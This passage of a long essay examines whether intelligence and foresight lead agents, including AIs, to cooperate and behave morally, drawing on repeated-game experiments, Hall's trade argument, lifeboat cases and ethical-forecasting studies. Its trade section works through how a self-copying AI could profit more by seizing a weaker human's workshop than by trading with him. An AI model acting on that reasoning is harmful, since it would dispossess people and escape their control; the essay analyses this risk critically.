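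This kind of foresight may depend on already having a conscience. Hershfield and colleagues suggest that somebody who feels close to her future self can sense how guilty or ashamed an act would make her feel, and so avoids it. An agent that never feels guilt would have no future guilt to avoid, even if it could predict its future perfectly.

### Repeated games in the laboratory

Experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas test the argument more directly. In *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, Jones (2008) compared experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. He found that students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. In *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?*, Collins uses this result to answer writers who suspect that intelligence helps cheats more than cooperators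 because cheating requires trickery.

Universities with high scores differ from others in many ways, including how rich their students are, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of intelligence. In a 1999 study of individual pairs, Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger had twins play 100 rounds against each other, and pairs with higher average IQs also cooperated more (a correlation of 0.31). But twins have reasons to be nice to each other that strangers lack.

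*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) reports an experiment in which strangers played a repeated game for money. The players, students at the University of Warwick, took a test of abstract puzzles and returned two days later for the game. The researchers had put high scorers in some sessions and low scorers in others without telling them. Two players who cooperated got 48 points each, and two who cheated got 25 each. If only one cheated, the cheater got 50 and the other player got 12. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner, and when a game ended the players moved on to new partners.

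Both groups at first cooperated at similar rates. Over the session the rate rose to between 80 and 90 per cent among the high scorers, but stayed at about 40 per cent among the low scorers. The low scorers more often cheated just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points but usually ended a profitable arrangement. Proto and colleagues compare this with a known lapse in which people can state a rule but fail to follow it. In games where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, the two groups kept to their agreements equally well.

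The high scorers were no nicer than the other group. Both groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was the right thing to do or because it made them feel nice. When the researchers reduced the chance of another round to 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. Intelligence helped players carry out a profitable plan, but it made little difference when future rounds were less likely.

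The formula for permanent punishment shows that cooperation in this game can be worthwhile once the discount factor reaches (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08, so it could have been worthwhile even when another round was only 50 per cent likely. But the formula assumes that players already trust each other. Suppose a new partner will either cooperate until someone cheats or always cheat. Cooperating at first is then worth the risk if the chance of meeting a cooperative partner is at least 16 per cent when another round is 75 per cent likely, and at least 38 per cent when another round is 50 per cent likely. The second threshold is higher because a shorter expected future leaves less time to make up the loss from trusting a cheat.

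Trust also depends on what players know about each other. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. More intelligent players had less trust in less able partners. But when Proto and colleagues mixed high and low scorers without telling them, cooperation rose over time in both groups. So intelligence may help people cooperate mainly when they think their partners are about as capable as they are. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that much more intelligent machines would cooperate with people.

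### Hall's argument from trade

Hall argues that AIs would gain by trading with people even if the AIs were far more productive. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either an hour. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes 8 doohickeys. You then trade him 12 widgets for his 8 doohickeys. You finish with 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe finishes with 12 widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours.

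The trade works because you could make two widgets in the time it takes you to make a doohickey, while Joe could make only one in the time it takes him. You both benefit if you give Joe between one and two widgets for a doohickey, and Hall's rate is one and a half. Joe has what economists call a comparative advantage in doohickeys, because he gives up fewer widgets to make one, even though he is worse than you at making everything.

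The arithmetic is right, but the gain to you is small, and it shrinks as you become more productive. Trading with Joe saves you half an hour a day. If you spend more than that explaining the work to him and checking it, you're better off making your own doohickeys. If you were a thousand times faster, his whole day's work would save you 1.8 seconds.

More importantly, comparative advantage shows only that trading beats not trading, and leaves out the option of taking Joe's workshop. If you make your own 8 doohickeys, you have time for 48 widgets a day, 4 fewer than you would have by trading. Suppose you are an AI that can copy itself, and a copy in Joe's workshop would be as productive as you are. You and the copy could make 8 doohickeys and 112 widgets a day, 60 more widgets than you would have by trading. You would leave Joe alone only if seizing and holding his workshop lost you more than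 that. Hall himself observes that two agents with different goals would each rather control a resource than let the other use it.

One possible reply is that most wealth can't be stolen. Hall cites World Bank figures for a different purpose, to show that countries with the rule of law are richer than lawless ones. In these figures, rich countries have $439,063 of wealth per person. Natural resources such as farmland make up 2 per cent of it, and produced capital such as factories and roads makes up 17 per cent. The remaining 80 per cent or so is intangible, mainly people's skills and the value of institutions such as the rule of law. An invader who drove out the population would therefore destroy most of the country's wealth.

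This is a good reason for one human society not to plunder another, and for an AI to keep the peace as long as it depends on human skills and institutions. But an AI with better skills of its own might have little use for intangible wealth such as Joe's education and considerable use for his land and electricity, which would then be worth taking.

Trade may not even keep Joe alive, although every exchange he makes benefits him. At the price most favourable to him, a day's work earns him 16 widgets. If he can no longer produce his own food, and a day's food and rent cost 20 widgets, he cannot live on what he earns.

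### Partners who cannot punish

In the original game, Anna's profit falls to 1 when Ben stops trusting her. If she is powerful enough to earn 2.5 without his cooperation, the discount factor needed to keep her honest rises from 0.5 to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8. If she can earn 2.9, it rises to about 0.95, and if she can earn 3 or more, no amount of patience will keep her honest. This is the problem behind Hall's warning that large differences in ability could remove the pressure to return favours.

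Ben may still be safe if others will punish Anna on his behalf. Hall expects AIs to keep track of many partners and associate with honest ones. If Anna has ten customers who would all leave once they learned that she had cheated one of them, a 1.1 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter her, rather than 11 per cent. Courts and police protect weak people in a similar way. But the customers have to believe Ben, care enough to act, and together be important enough to Anna that losing them would hurt her.

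Some victims cannot punish the people who harm them. A company that buries waste in drums that will leak in two hundred years need not fear the people who will drink the water. Farm animals cannot retaliate against a farmer who mistreats them. Foresight can make such conduct worse, because a better forecaster can more reliably identify victims who will never be able to respond.

Cooperation can break down even between equals if they know when it will end. If Anna and Ben know that they will trade exactly ten times, neither has anything to lose by cheating in the tenth round. Both can predict this, so good behaviour in the ninth round earns no reward in the tenth, and they may as well cheat in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Two perfectly selfish and far-sighted traders would therefore never cooperate, while a trader who could think only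 two rounds ahead would stay honest for most of the partnership.

People do not always reason this way. Proto and colleagues cite 2009 research on the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or let it grow. In that research, people trained in backward reasoning came closer to the selfish prediction of taking the money at once. But Steven Levitt and colleagues did not find this effect of expertise when they tested chess players in 2011. Uncertainty about when a relationship will end also protects cooperation, so an agent that could predict the ending accurately might have less reason to behave well.

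### Whether self-interested honesty is morality

Anna behaves morally by being honest, but her motive isn't moral, because she would send rags if she could get away with it. Ben gets his cloth whatever her motive, and he may not care what it is.

The motive matters because it affects what an agent does when circumstances change. Suppose two accountants have kept honest books for ten years, one because she cares about her clients and the other because she fears the auditors. Their books would look the same. But if the auditors stop coming, only the first can be relied on to stay honest, and the more skilled the second is, the more harm she could do.

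Hall thinks designers must give AIs a conscience rather than rely on self-interest alone. But he also sees self-interest as stabilising, because a community can use rewards and punishments to influence an agent that wants something for itself more easily than one that doesn't. This is a reasonable case for using incentives as a second line of defence, as long as the community remains strong enough to apply them.

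The philosopher David Gauthier tried to reconcile self-interest with morality in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that self-interested people have reason to become the kind of people who keep fair agreements even when breaking one would benefit them. People can often tell roughly what others are like, and they offer the best opportunities to those they trust. Someone who decides case by case whether to cheat will therefore miss deals that a reliable person gets. If Gauthier is right, foresight can lead an agent to change its own motives and stop looking for chances to cheat.

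However, the argument depends on how well people can tell who is trustworthy. If Anna can look trustworthy without being so, she gets both the good deals and the profits of cheating, and she has no self-interested reason to change. Gauthier also accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out those who have nothing to offer in return, including animals and people not yet born.

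## The argument that foresight removes false dilemmas

In the merchants' game, Anna and Ben can send only cloth or rags. Real merchants can also open the crates together before either takes one away. Then even an impatient merchant who will never see the other again gains nothing by packing rags. Here intelligence improves conduct by finding an option that removes the reason to cheat.

Some optimists apply the same idea to the hardest moral choices. The crew of an overloaded lifeboat may think they have to throw some passengers into the sea or let everyone drown. A more intelligent crew might think of something better, or might have refused to sail with too few boats. No single writer seems to set out this argument in full, but several supply parts of it, and a reconstruction needs three premises:

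1. Many choices that seem to offer only wrong options include an acceptable one that the agent has not noticed, or would have included one if somebody had acted earlier.
2. An agent with more foresight finds more of these acceptable options, and finds them sooner.
3. An agent that finds an acceptable option takes it.

If all three premises are true, agents with more foresight will less often do wrong for lack of an alternative. The first premise depends partly on logic and partly on how real emergencies arise. Only observation can settle the second. Hume would reject the third for any agent that does not already want to act acceptably.

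### Where the argument comes from

Hall comes close to the argument when he discusses the "horizon effect". A chess program that looks six moves ahead can miss a loss on the seventh, which lies beyond its horizon. Hall thinks people have a similar weakness, and that conscience partly makes up for it by overriding what looks sensible at the time. He expects AIs to need this correction less as wider experience extends their horizon. But an agent that overestimates how far ahead it can see may drop the correction while it still needs it.

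Hall also gives a prehistoric example resembling a lifeboat dilemma. When food ran short, sharing it equally could have killed everyone, so people of high rank ate and the rest starved. He thinks a strong respect for rank evolved because it allowed groups to do this without fighting. Modern technology produces so much that the original reason for the arrangement is gone. This is a good example of knowledge removing a dilemma, although the change took thousands of years and didn't help the people who starved.

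The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people could achieve anything the laws of nature allow if they knew how, and that all evils therefore come from a lack of knowledge. If he is right, many dilemmas have a solution in principle. But a crew whose boat is sinking tonight cannot use a solution discovered next century, and Deutsch himself expects new problems to keep arising.

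In *The Ethics of Emergencies* (1964), the novelist Ayn Rand objects to philosophers who derive moral rules from shipwrecks. She defines an emergency as an unchosen and unexpected event, limited in time, that makes human survival impossible. She argues that such events are rare and that "men do not live in lifeboats", citing the fortunes that insurance companies have made. This is weak evidence, because an insurer can make a fortune in a very dangerous world if it predicts losses accurately and charges enough.

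A commentary in New Ideal, a journal of the Ayn Rand Institute, on Rand's essay suggests that people who get better at living in ordinary times may be less likely to end up in a lifeboat. This is plausible for risks that people choose themselves, but passengers don't control some risks, such as how many lifeboats their ship carries.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on rationality and AI risk, discusses false dilemmas in *The Third Alternative*. Some parents defend the story of Santa Claus because it gives children a sense of wonder and a reason to behave. They compare telling the story with doing nothing, and overlook taking the children to watch a rocket launch and praising them when they are good. Yudkowsky points out that people have to generate options before they can compare them. He thinks most people fail because they never decide to look for a better option or will not accept one,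 rather than because the search is too hard.

### Options and requirements

A dilemma exists when no available option meets every moral requirement. In a review of M. V. Dougherty's book *Moral Dilemmas in Medieval Thought* (2011), William Mann describes a case that medieval writers discussed. Someone is hiding a fugitive, and the fugitive's enemy asks where he is. The person hiding him believes that lying is always wrong and that betraying him would also be wrong.

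| | She does not lie | She does not betray him |
|---|---|---|
| She tells the truth | Yes | No |
| She lies | No | Yes |
| She refuses to answer | Yes | Yes |

If she had only the first two options, she would face a dilemma. The medieval writers noticed that she could also stay silent, and held that the enemy, not she, would be responsible for any evil that followed.

Adding options can remove a dilemma but cannot create one, provided the agent loses none of the options it already had. Let *O* be the set of options open to the agent, and let *A* be the set of acts that meet every requirement. A dilemma exists when *O* and *A* have no member in common. A new option that belongs to *A* removes the dilemma. If *O* and *A* already had a member in common, they still do after the agent gains options, because that member remains open and acceptable.

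The proof assumes that *A* stays the same when *O* grows, but some requirements change with *O*. Greenspan (1983) describes the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus's example of a doctor with two patients in equal need, who ought to save each but cannot save both. Suppose the patients are on different islands and the doctor, who has no boat, can reach only one. She treats that patient, and nobody can accuse her of failing the other. With a boat, she could reach either patient but not both in time. The added option creates a dilemma because her duty to help extends to everyone she is able to help.

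The boat gives the patient on the far island a chance of treatment that he did not have before, so it would be odd to call it a misfortune. The number of dilemmas an agent faces is therefore a poor measure of how well things are going.

The doctor's case also shows which kinds of morality produce dilemmas. A code that only forbids acts, such as lying and killing, rarely leaves a person without an acceptable option, because she can usually obey every prohibition by doing nothing. Dilemmas become much more common when the code also requires people to help others or keep their promises. The medieval solution to the fugitive's case works partly because it requires little of the woman. If she has a duty to keep the man safe, and his enemy will take her silence as a yes, refusing to answer breaks that duty.

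Foresight can also help a person who is unsure which act is right. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) distinguishes this uncertainty from a genuine dilemma, in which the person will do wrong whatever she does. A doctor who does not know which of two drugs will cure a patient needs a test. If she knows the right drug but has only one dose for two dying patients, she needs a second dose rather than a test.

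### Noticing an option and creating one

As with the cracked bridge, a third option may already exist, or someone may have to create it by acting early. The woman hiding the fugitive only has to notice that she can stay silent, unless silence would give him away. In that case, she would have needed to start refusing all questions about her guests years earlier, so that nobody could learn anything from a refusal now.

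A dilemma is false if the agent can escape it by noticing an acceptable option. If no such option exists, the dilemma is genuine, even if it was easy to prevent. The crew of a lifeboat already at sea may face a genuine dilemma because somebody else failed to think ahead a year earlier. Extraordinary intelligence would not help the crew much if every plan that might save everyone requires a second boat.

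A case from Plato's *Republic*, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, falls between these two. A man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is no longer in his right mind. He ought to return it, but doing so would be dangerous. An intelligent borrower might notice that he can still meet his obligation by returning the weapon once his friend recovers. A more far-sighted one might have asked what to do in such a case when he borrowed the weapon.

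Foresight sometimes means getting rid of options. A bank clerk who can open the safe at any hour may have to choose between handing over the depositors' money and watching a robber shoot a hostage. If the safe has a time lock and every robber knows it, nobody has a reason to put her in that position. The rule that more options cannot create a dilemma compares sets of options within a single situation, and does not cover how other people respond to the options an agent has.

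### What it costs to look for a better plan

Looking for another option takes time, and an emergency may get worse in the meantime. Suppose 30 people are in a lifeboat too full to survive the night. If they sacrifice 10, the other 20 will certainly live. If they could work out a safe way of taking turns in the water, holding on to the side, 24 would survive on average. But nobody has worked it out yet, and while they try, a wave has a 10 per cent chance of sinking the boat and drowning everyone.

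Let *p* be the chance that they find the plan. If the boat survives the search, 24 people live on average when they have found it, and 20 when they have not and fall back on the sacrifice. The expected number of survivors is

0.9 × [24*p* + 20(1 − *p*)] = 18 + 3.6*p*.

This exceeds 20 only if *p* is greater than 2/3.6, or about 56 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on how dangerous the delay is.

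| Risk of losing everyone during the search | Chance of finding the plan must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 15% | 88% |
| 20% | Not worth searching even if success is certain |

More intelligent sailors would be more likely to find the plan and would probably find it faster, so the search would more often be worthwhile for them. They would gain far more by thinking about it in the harbour, where the search endangers nobody and is worthwhile even with a small chance of success.

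The calculation counts only survivors. Somebody who thinks that killing the ten is worse than letting them drown would accept a longer search before killing them, and somebody who thinks killing them is absolutely forbidden would never do it. Taking turns removes the dilemma if the crew must only avoid killing anyone and avoid letting everyone drown. It does not remove the dilemma if the crew must keep everybody alive, because six people still die on average.

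The people in the boat may also disagree about whether to look for the better plan of taking turns in the water. If they would otherwise draw lots, each has a 67 per cent chance of surviving the sacrifice, compared with 80 per cent if they take turns and share the risk equally, so they all have a reason to hope that the plan exists. But if everyone knows that the ten weakest would go overboard, the other twenty are certain to survive the sacrifice, while taking turns would give each of them a 20 per cent chance of dying. If those twenty care only about themselves, they will not look for the better plan even when looking is safe.

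Yudkowsky describes a milder version of this in everyday life. People who find a policy that suits them and has some benefit for others tend to stop looking for a better one at once. He suggests spending five minutes by an actual clock trying to think of something better, and asking honestly whether one would be glad to find it. A parent or a politician can easily spare five minutes, but people in a sinking boat may not be able to. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, a blog that carried the essay, objected that limited time can make a dilemma real because there are always far more possible alternatives than anyone can try.

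### Lifeboats at sea and in court

In April 1841 the American ship *William Brown* struck an iceberg while sailing from Liverpool to Philadelphia. It carried only two boats, and about thirty passengers went down with it. Some forty people crowded into the larger boat, which leaked. The next morning the mate in charge warned the captain, who was in the other boat, that they would have to draw lots and throw people overboard unless he took some of them. The captain told him to leave that as a last resort, and the boats separated. That night the weather worsened and the crew threw more than a dozen passengers into the sea, without drawing lots or sacrificing any sailors. A ship rescued the survivors the following morning.

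In *United States v. Holmes* (1842), a jury convicted one of the sailors, Alexander Holmes, of manslaughter, and he received six months in prison. The judge had told the jurors that passengers should take priority over any sailors not needed to work the boat, and that people with equal claims should draw lots. A lottery would have been fairer, but just as many people might have died. The crew may not have been able to wait for the rescue next morning, because the crowded boat might have sunk in the night. But according to the record, the mate foresaw the danger most of a day ahead, and he and the captain did not use the time to agree on a better plan.

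The four crew members of the English yacht *Mignonette* had longer to think. After it sank in the South Atlantic in July 1884, they drifted in a dinghy with two tins of turnips and no supply of fresh water. Around the twentieth day, the captain, Tom Dudley, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was seventeen and already very ill. The mate, Edwin Stephens, had agreed to the killing. The three survivors ate Parker's body, and a ship picked them up four days later.

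In *R v Dudley and Stephens*, the court held that necessity was no defence to murder. The jury had found that the men would probably have died within the four days before their rescue if they had not eaten Parker, but also that he was likely to have died before them. Waiting for him to die instead of killing him therefore seems an acceptable third option, but the men could not know whether they would outlive him by long enough, or whether a ship would come. The judge pointed out that rescue might have come the next day or never, and that in either case the killing would have been useless. His argument is incomplete, because rescue came between these extremes, when the killing had probably saved three lives.

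The *Titanic* is a clear example of a preventable shortage. In April 1912 it had lifeboat places for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people on board. This was legal because British rules set the number of boats by a ship's tonnage, on a scale that stopped at 10,000 tons, and the *Titanic* measured about 46,000. An international convention signed in 1914 required a place for everyone. Anyone who had compared the number of places with the number of people could have proposed this rule earlier.

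The crew also failed to use some of the options they had on the night. Only about 700 people survived, so well over 400 places in the boats went unused, many of them because officers lowered boats half empty. Extra boats would have saved fewer people than they had room for, since the crew barely had time to launch the ones they had. Afterwards most of the boats did not go back for the people in the water, because those on board feared that swimmers would swamp them. Harold Lowe, the officer in charge of Lifeboat 14, got round this by moving his passengers into other boats and returning with an almost empty one. But he waited until the crowd in the water had thinned, which made the return safe for his crew but left hardly anyone to rescue. He pulled out only four people, one of whom soon died.

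Adding lifeboats could also be dangerous. In July 1915 the excursion ship *Eastland* rolled over beside its dock in Chicago with about 2,500 people on board, and 844 died. The ship had a history of instability, and earlier that month its owners had added lifeboats and rafts, as American law was coming to require after the *Titanic*. The historian George Hilton argued in 1995 that their weight, high on the upper decks, was enough to capsize it. Other causes probably contributed, including poor handling of the ballast. The ship went over within minutes, too fast for anyone to use the boats. The reformers had correctly foreseen one kind of disaster, but a rule that suited large ocean liners made a top-heavy lake steamer more dangerous.

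These cases support the premise that earlier action could have prevented many dilemmas, but they give less support to the idea that the person in the dilemma needs more intelligence. Neither Holmes nor the passengers he threw overboard chose how many boats the *William Brown* carried. The owners did, but boats cost money and the owners did not expect to need a place in one themselves. Greater foresight might not have made them behave better unless they also cared about their passengers or feared legal consequences.

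### Dilemmas that begin with an earlier choice

According to Mann, medieval commentators on the twelfth-century lawyer Gratian held that genuine dilemmas do not exist. They argued that an all-knowing being could see at least one right act in every situation, so people who feel trapped are ignorant of something and are to blame for their ignorance. This is an extreme version of the view that intelligence removes dilemmas. The claim about blame seems much too harsh, because a right act may exist that a frightened person cannot find.

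Thomas Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, accepted that people can face dilemmas, but only through some earlier fault of their own. The biblical story of Jephthah tests this claim. Jephthah vows that if he wins a battle, he will sacrifice the first creature he sees when he comes home. He sees his daughter first, and must either kill her or break his word to God. With a little foresight, he would have considered who was likely to come out of his house. But Mann thinks Aquinas leaves the case unresolved, because Aquinas implies both that Jephthah should not keep his vow and that every vow must be kept.

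Aquinas treated another case differently. A priest must drink the wine left in the chalice at mass, but somebody has poisoned it. If he drinks it, he kills himself, and if he does not, he neglects his duty. The priest has done nothing wrong beforehand, so on Aquinas's theory he cannot be in a dilemma. Aquinas concludes that nobody has a duty to drink poisoned wine, which removes the dilemma by correcting a requirement rather than adding an option. Intelligence could help people make such corrections too, although they are also an easy way to excuse oneself from an inconvenient duty.

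Even if every dilemma came from an earlier fault, a person already in one would still need to know what to do. The encyclopedia article *Ethical dilemma* describes a debate about theories that rule out dilemmas only for people who have always obeyed the theory. Critics find this too weak. Somebody who has made two incompatible promises needs a reason to keep one and break the other, and telling her that she should not have made both is little help. Mann reports that by the time of Johannes Capreolus (died 1444), followers of Aquinas had come to hold that even a person at fault always has a way out that does not require choosing the lesser evil.

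Marcus took a different view in her 1980 paper *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency*. She accepted that people can face genuine dilemmas through no fault of their own, but denied that this shows the moral rules contradict each other, as many philosophers had thought. She counted a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible situation in which people could obey them all. Her example was a simple card game in which two players each turn over a card. Black beats red, and a high card beats a low one. If one player turns over a black three and the other a red nine, the rules conflict. But the cards can be ordered so that this never happens, and the players can then obey both rules throughout the game.

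She concluded that if the rules are sound and the conflicts come from how the world happens to be arranged, people also have a duty to arrange their lives and institutions so that conflicts arise less often. Guilt after a dilemma is useful because it gives a person a reason to do this. A doctor who could save only one of two patients has done nothing that deserves punishment, but she may be right to feel bad about the patient she could not save and to press the hospital to hire another doctor.

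This is probably the best philosophical support for the argument from foresight, because it explains why foresight matters even when nobody is to blame. It also makes foresight a duty, whereas the optimists treat it only as a skill. But having fewer conflicts is not always better. *Ruth Barcan Marcus and Modality (7)*, an essay on the website 3:16 AM, suggests that people with serious commitments often face moral conflicts. A person who made no promises, had no children and worked for nobody could avoid many of these conflicts, but she would break few requirements mostly because she had few.

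### Whether the Earth is a lifeboat

In 1974 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued against aid to poor countries by comparing each rich nation to a lifeboat with fifty people on board and room for ten more, surrounded by a hundred swimmers. If the passengers take in everyone, the boat sinks. If they take in ten, they lose their safety margin and still have to choose which ten. Hardin concluded that they should admit nobody. He also argued that sending food would allow poor populations to grow until even more people starved.

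The philosopher Onora O'Neill replied in *Lifeboat Earth* (1975) by asking what supplies the boat carries. If it has too little food and water, some people will die whatever anyone does. If it has enough, but some passengers keep so much that others die, those passengers have killed them and cannot plead necessity. O'Neill thought that the Earth of the 1970s had enough. She added that supplies might one day run short, so people who have a duty not to kill also have a duty to support policies that would prevent or delay famine, including policies on population and resource use.

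Hardin and O'Neill both relied on foresight. Hardin predicted a catastrophe and concluded that rich countries should refuse to help, while O'Neill considered a similar catastrophe and concluded that they should act before it came. An intelligent agent that shared Hardin's prediction and had no wish to help strangers could have used his argument to justify leaving them to starve.

So far, O'Neill's description of the options has fit events better than Hardin's. The world's population has roughly doubled since 1974, but famine kills a much smaller share of it than in the middle of the twentieth century. Farmers raised their yields, and the average number of children per woman fell from more than four to about 2.3. In India, one of the countries Hardin had in mind, it fell from above five to about two. This doesn't prove that there will always be enough food, but it shows how a vivid comparison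 can hide options. Hardin compared the poor to swimmers around a lifeboat, which left out their ability to grow more food and have fewer children.

### Conflicts that nobody can foresee

Even a very intelligent agent cannot foresee everything. Rand thought emergencies were exceptional, but she accepted that unforeseeable disasters can strike because people are not omnipotent. Some events depend on details too small to measure, and others on discoveries that nobody has made yet. A doctor in 1900 could not have known to prepare for a virus that did not yet exist, however carefully she thought, but she could have prepared for epidemics in general by building spare wards.

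General preparation of this kind answers part of the objection. A ship with a lifeboat place for everyone is ready for icebergs, fires and collisions, and its owners don't have to predict which will happen. But spare capacity is expensive, and somebody has to decide when to stop adding it. Suppose a hospital with ten ventilators has a 5 per cent chance of a shortage in any given year, and buying another ten would reduce that to 0.1 per cent. After that, the same money might save more lives if the hospital spent it on vaccines. A far-sighted hospital could therefore have good reasons to accept that in a rare year its doctors will have to choose which patients get a ventilator.

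Enemies also create some dilemmas. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as an example, a guard at a concentration camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. Her duty to protect one child conflicts with the same duty to the other. She has not overlooked a way out, because the guard can block anything she suggests. If everyone became more intelligent, the mother might be better at escaping before she faced the choice, but the guard would be better at preventing her. Such dilemmas depend on the difference in power, which a general rise in intelligence could leave unchanged or increase.

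### Thought experiments with no way out

Philosophers who write thought experiments about lifeboats and runaway trolleys usually rule out other options on purpose. They want to know which requirement should give way when two conflict, much as a physicist ignores friction to study the effect of gravity. A student who says she would shout a warning to the people on the track may be showing good sense, but she has not answered the question. So the argument from foresight shows at most that these thought experiments are a poor guide to how often real people have only two choices, not that they are pointless.

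The editing of Tom Godwin's science fiction story *The Cold Equations* (1954) illustrates the difference. In the story, a pilot carrying medicine to a distant planet finds a girl hidden on board. He has too little fuel to land with her added weight, so he has to put her out into space. Godwin's editor, John W. Campbell, said he sent the story back several times because Godwin kept thinking of ingenious ways to save her.

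The writer Cory Doctorow has criticised such stories for encouraging short-sightedness. He argues that the girl dies because the author decided that the ship would carry no spare fuel and that nobody would guard the door, not because of the laws of physics, and that a real company that made those decisions would be negligent. Practical Ethics' *The cold equations of ethics* raises the question of whether philosophers who design thought experiments have a similar responsibility. Perhaps they do when they write for policymakers, who may assume that the two options are the only ones. A judge or minister who faces a supposed necessity should ask who removed the other options and whether that person benefits.

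Another commenter on Overcoming Bias suggested combining the two approaches by switching the trolley first and then making every effort to stop it. That is sensible if the first step leaves other options open, and a switched trolley may still stop before it reaches the one person on the other track. Throwing somebody out of a lifeboat in cold water leaves almost no time to reconsider, so it makes more sense to try everything reversible first. Somebody who sees further ahead should be better at telling which steps are reversible, but she also has to decide what to do if the search for alternatives fails, and for that she needs an answer to the philosophers' question.

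### New knowledge and new duties

Knowledge can also create duties, as the boat did for the doctor on the island. In *Moralizing Technology* (2011), the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek discusses ultrasound scans in pregnancy, which can indicate a raised chance that a child will have Down's syndrome. The parents then have to decide whether to have a further test, which may carry a small risk of miscarriage, and perhaps whether to end the pregnancy. Before such scans existed, parents did not face these decisions. Verbeek adds that declining the scan is now also a choice, for which other people may hold the parents responsible.

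Some parents may think it would be wrong to end the pregnancy and also wrong to bring a child into the world with a condition they feel unable to cope with. For them, technology has turned a misfortune into a dilemma. A more intelligent species with better tests would face such choices about more conditions and with longer warning. Outside medicine, too, once a government can forecast a drought six months ahead, people can blame the government for a famine that earlier generations would have blamed on the weather.

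A defender of foresight can reply that the new duties usually come with new benefits. A government that can forecast a drought can store grain, so fewer people starve, even if more officials deserve blame. Some prenatal scans also lead to treatment, since surgeons can now operate on certain fetuses with spina bifida. But where no treatment exists, a scan may give some parents months of worry and a decision they would have preferred not to face, although others value the time to prepare.

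The reply works less well as a defence of deliberate ignorance. A shipowner who avoids having a vessel inspected, so that he will have no duty to repair it, leaves his passengers in as much danger as before. If he could easily have found out about the danger, most people would blame him as they would an owner who knew. Parents who decline a scan for an untreatable condition are in a different position, because the information would not have let anyone protect the child. The strength of the duty to look ahead therefore depends on who would be harmed by the ignorance and whether anyone could use the knowledge to help them.

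## Whether looking further ahead turns up better options in practice

Lifeboat disasters become famous because they go badly, so they are a poor guide to how often foresight helps. Psychologists have tested the idea more directly by asking students to predict the results of their decisions. Other evidence comes from business decisions, driverless cars and an AI model whose developer deliberately left it with few options.

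### Students who predict before they decide

The psychologist Michael Mumford and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma treat predicting consequences as one of the main steps in an ethical decision. In *Strategies in Forecasting Outcomes in Ethical Decision-Making* (2010), Stenmark, Antes and colleagues asked students to play the main character in several ethical problems. The students analysed what had caused each problem, predicted what might happen and then decided what to do. Those who made better forecasts also made more ethical decisions, and so did those who picked out the most important causes. Time pressure affected neither the forecasts nor the decisions.

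In its next experiment, the group studied the forecasts more closely. In *Consequences Identification in Forecasting and Ethical Decision-making* (Stenmark, Antes and colleagues, 2011), 104 psychology students played a manager at an imaginary electronics firm. Each student read eight emails from colleagues who wanted help with a problem, such as how to handle research data. The student listed possible actions, predicted their consequences, and wrote down a decision and the reasons for it. In the dissertation behind the article, which has the same title, Stenmark (2010) explains that the problems were everyday and ambiguous, so no answer was obviously right.

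Four doctoral students, who had trained for 20 hours, scored each forecast from 1 to 5 on three qualities: how detailed it was, how many connected elements it contained, and how well it covered the critical aspects of the problem. The average score was the measure of the forecast's quality. They also scored the ethics of each decision on the same scale, looking for personal responsibility, regard for other people's welfare and respect for social obligations.

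Forecast quality predicted the ethics score fairly strongly. Among students of the same sex, with equal motivation and in the same experimental condition, those whose forecasts were one standard deviation better made decisions that scored, on average, about 0.46 standard deviations higher on ethics. Adding forecast quality to the model raised the share of variation in ethics scores it explained from 19 to 37 per cent.

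However, the students who looked further ahead did not make more ethical decisions. The judges had also rated whether the predicted consequences were short-term or long-term, but neither this rating nor the number of consequences a student listed was significantly related to the ethics score. Students who identified the most important consequences did score higher.

In a later experiment, reported in *Forecasting and ethical decision-making*, Stenmark (2013) gave 76 students four of these email problems. Students who made better forecasts again made more ethical decisions, but those who listed more consequences made less ethical ones (a coefficient of −0.39). Mentioning consequences for other people went with more ethical decisions (0.53), while mentioning consequences for oneself made no difference. A student may think about what will happen to other people because she already cares about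 them, so her forecast may reflect her motives as well as her foresight.

The 2013 results warrant some caution. The article's text reports that students who identified the most important consequences made more ethical decisions, but the coefficient for this relationship is negative in the table.

### What the forecast scores leave open

Stenmark and colleagues adjusted for motivation and gender, but not for intelligence. The questionnaires described in Stenmark's dissertation asked about the students' background and how difficult, engaging and motivating they had found the task, but there was no intelligence test. An intelligent student might write both a better forecast and a better-argued decision, even if forecasting did not improve the decision.

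That possibility is realistic because intelligence predicts forecasting skill. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock and co-authors, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 world events over two years. Cognitive ability was one of the main predictors of accuracy, along with political knowledge and open-mindedness.

Those forecasters' predictions could be checked against what later happened. The electronics firm case had no later events to check, so the judges could score only how thorough a forecast looked. A more thorough forecast can be less accurate. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports 19 experiments in which people predicted the results of professional sports games. Those who made detailed predictions, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting which team would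 win.

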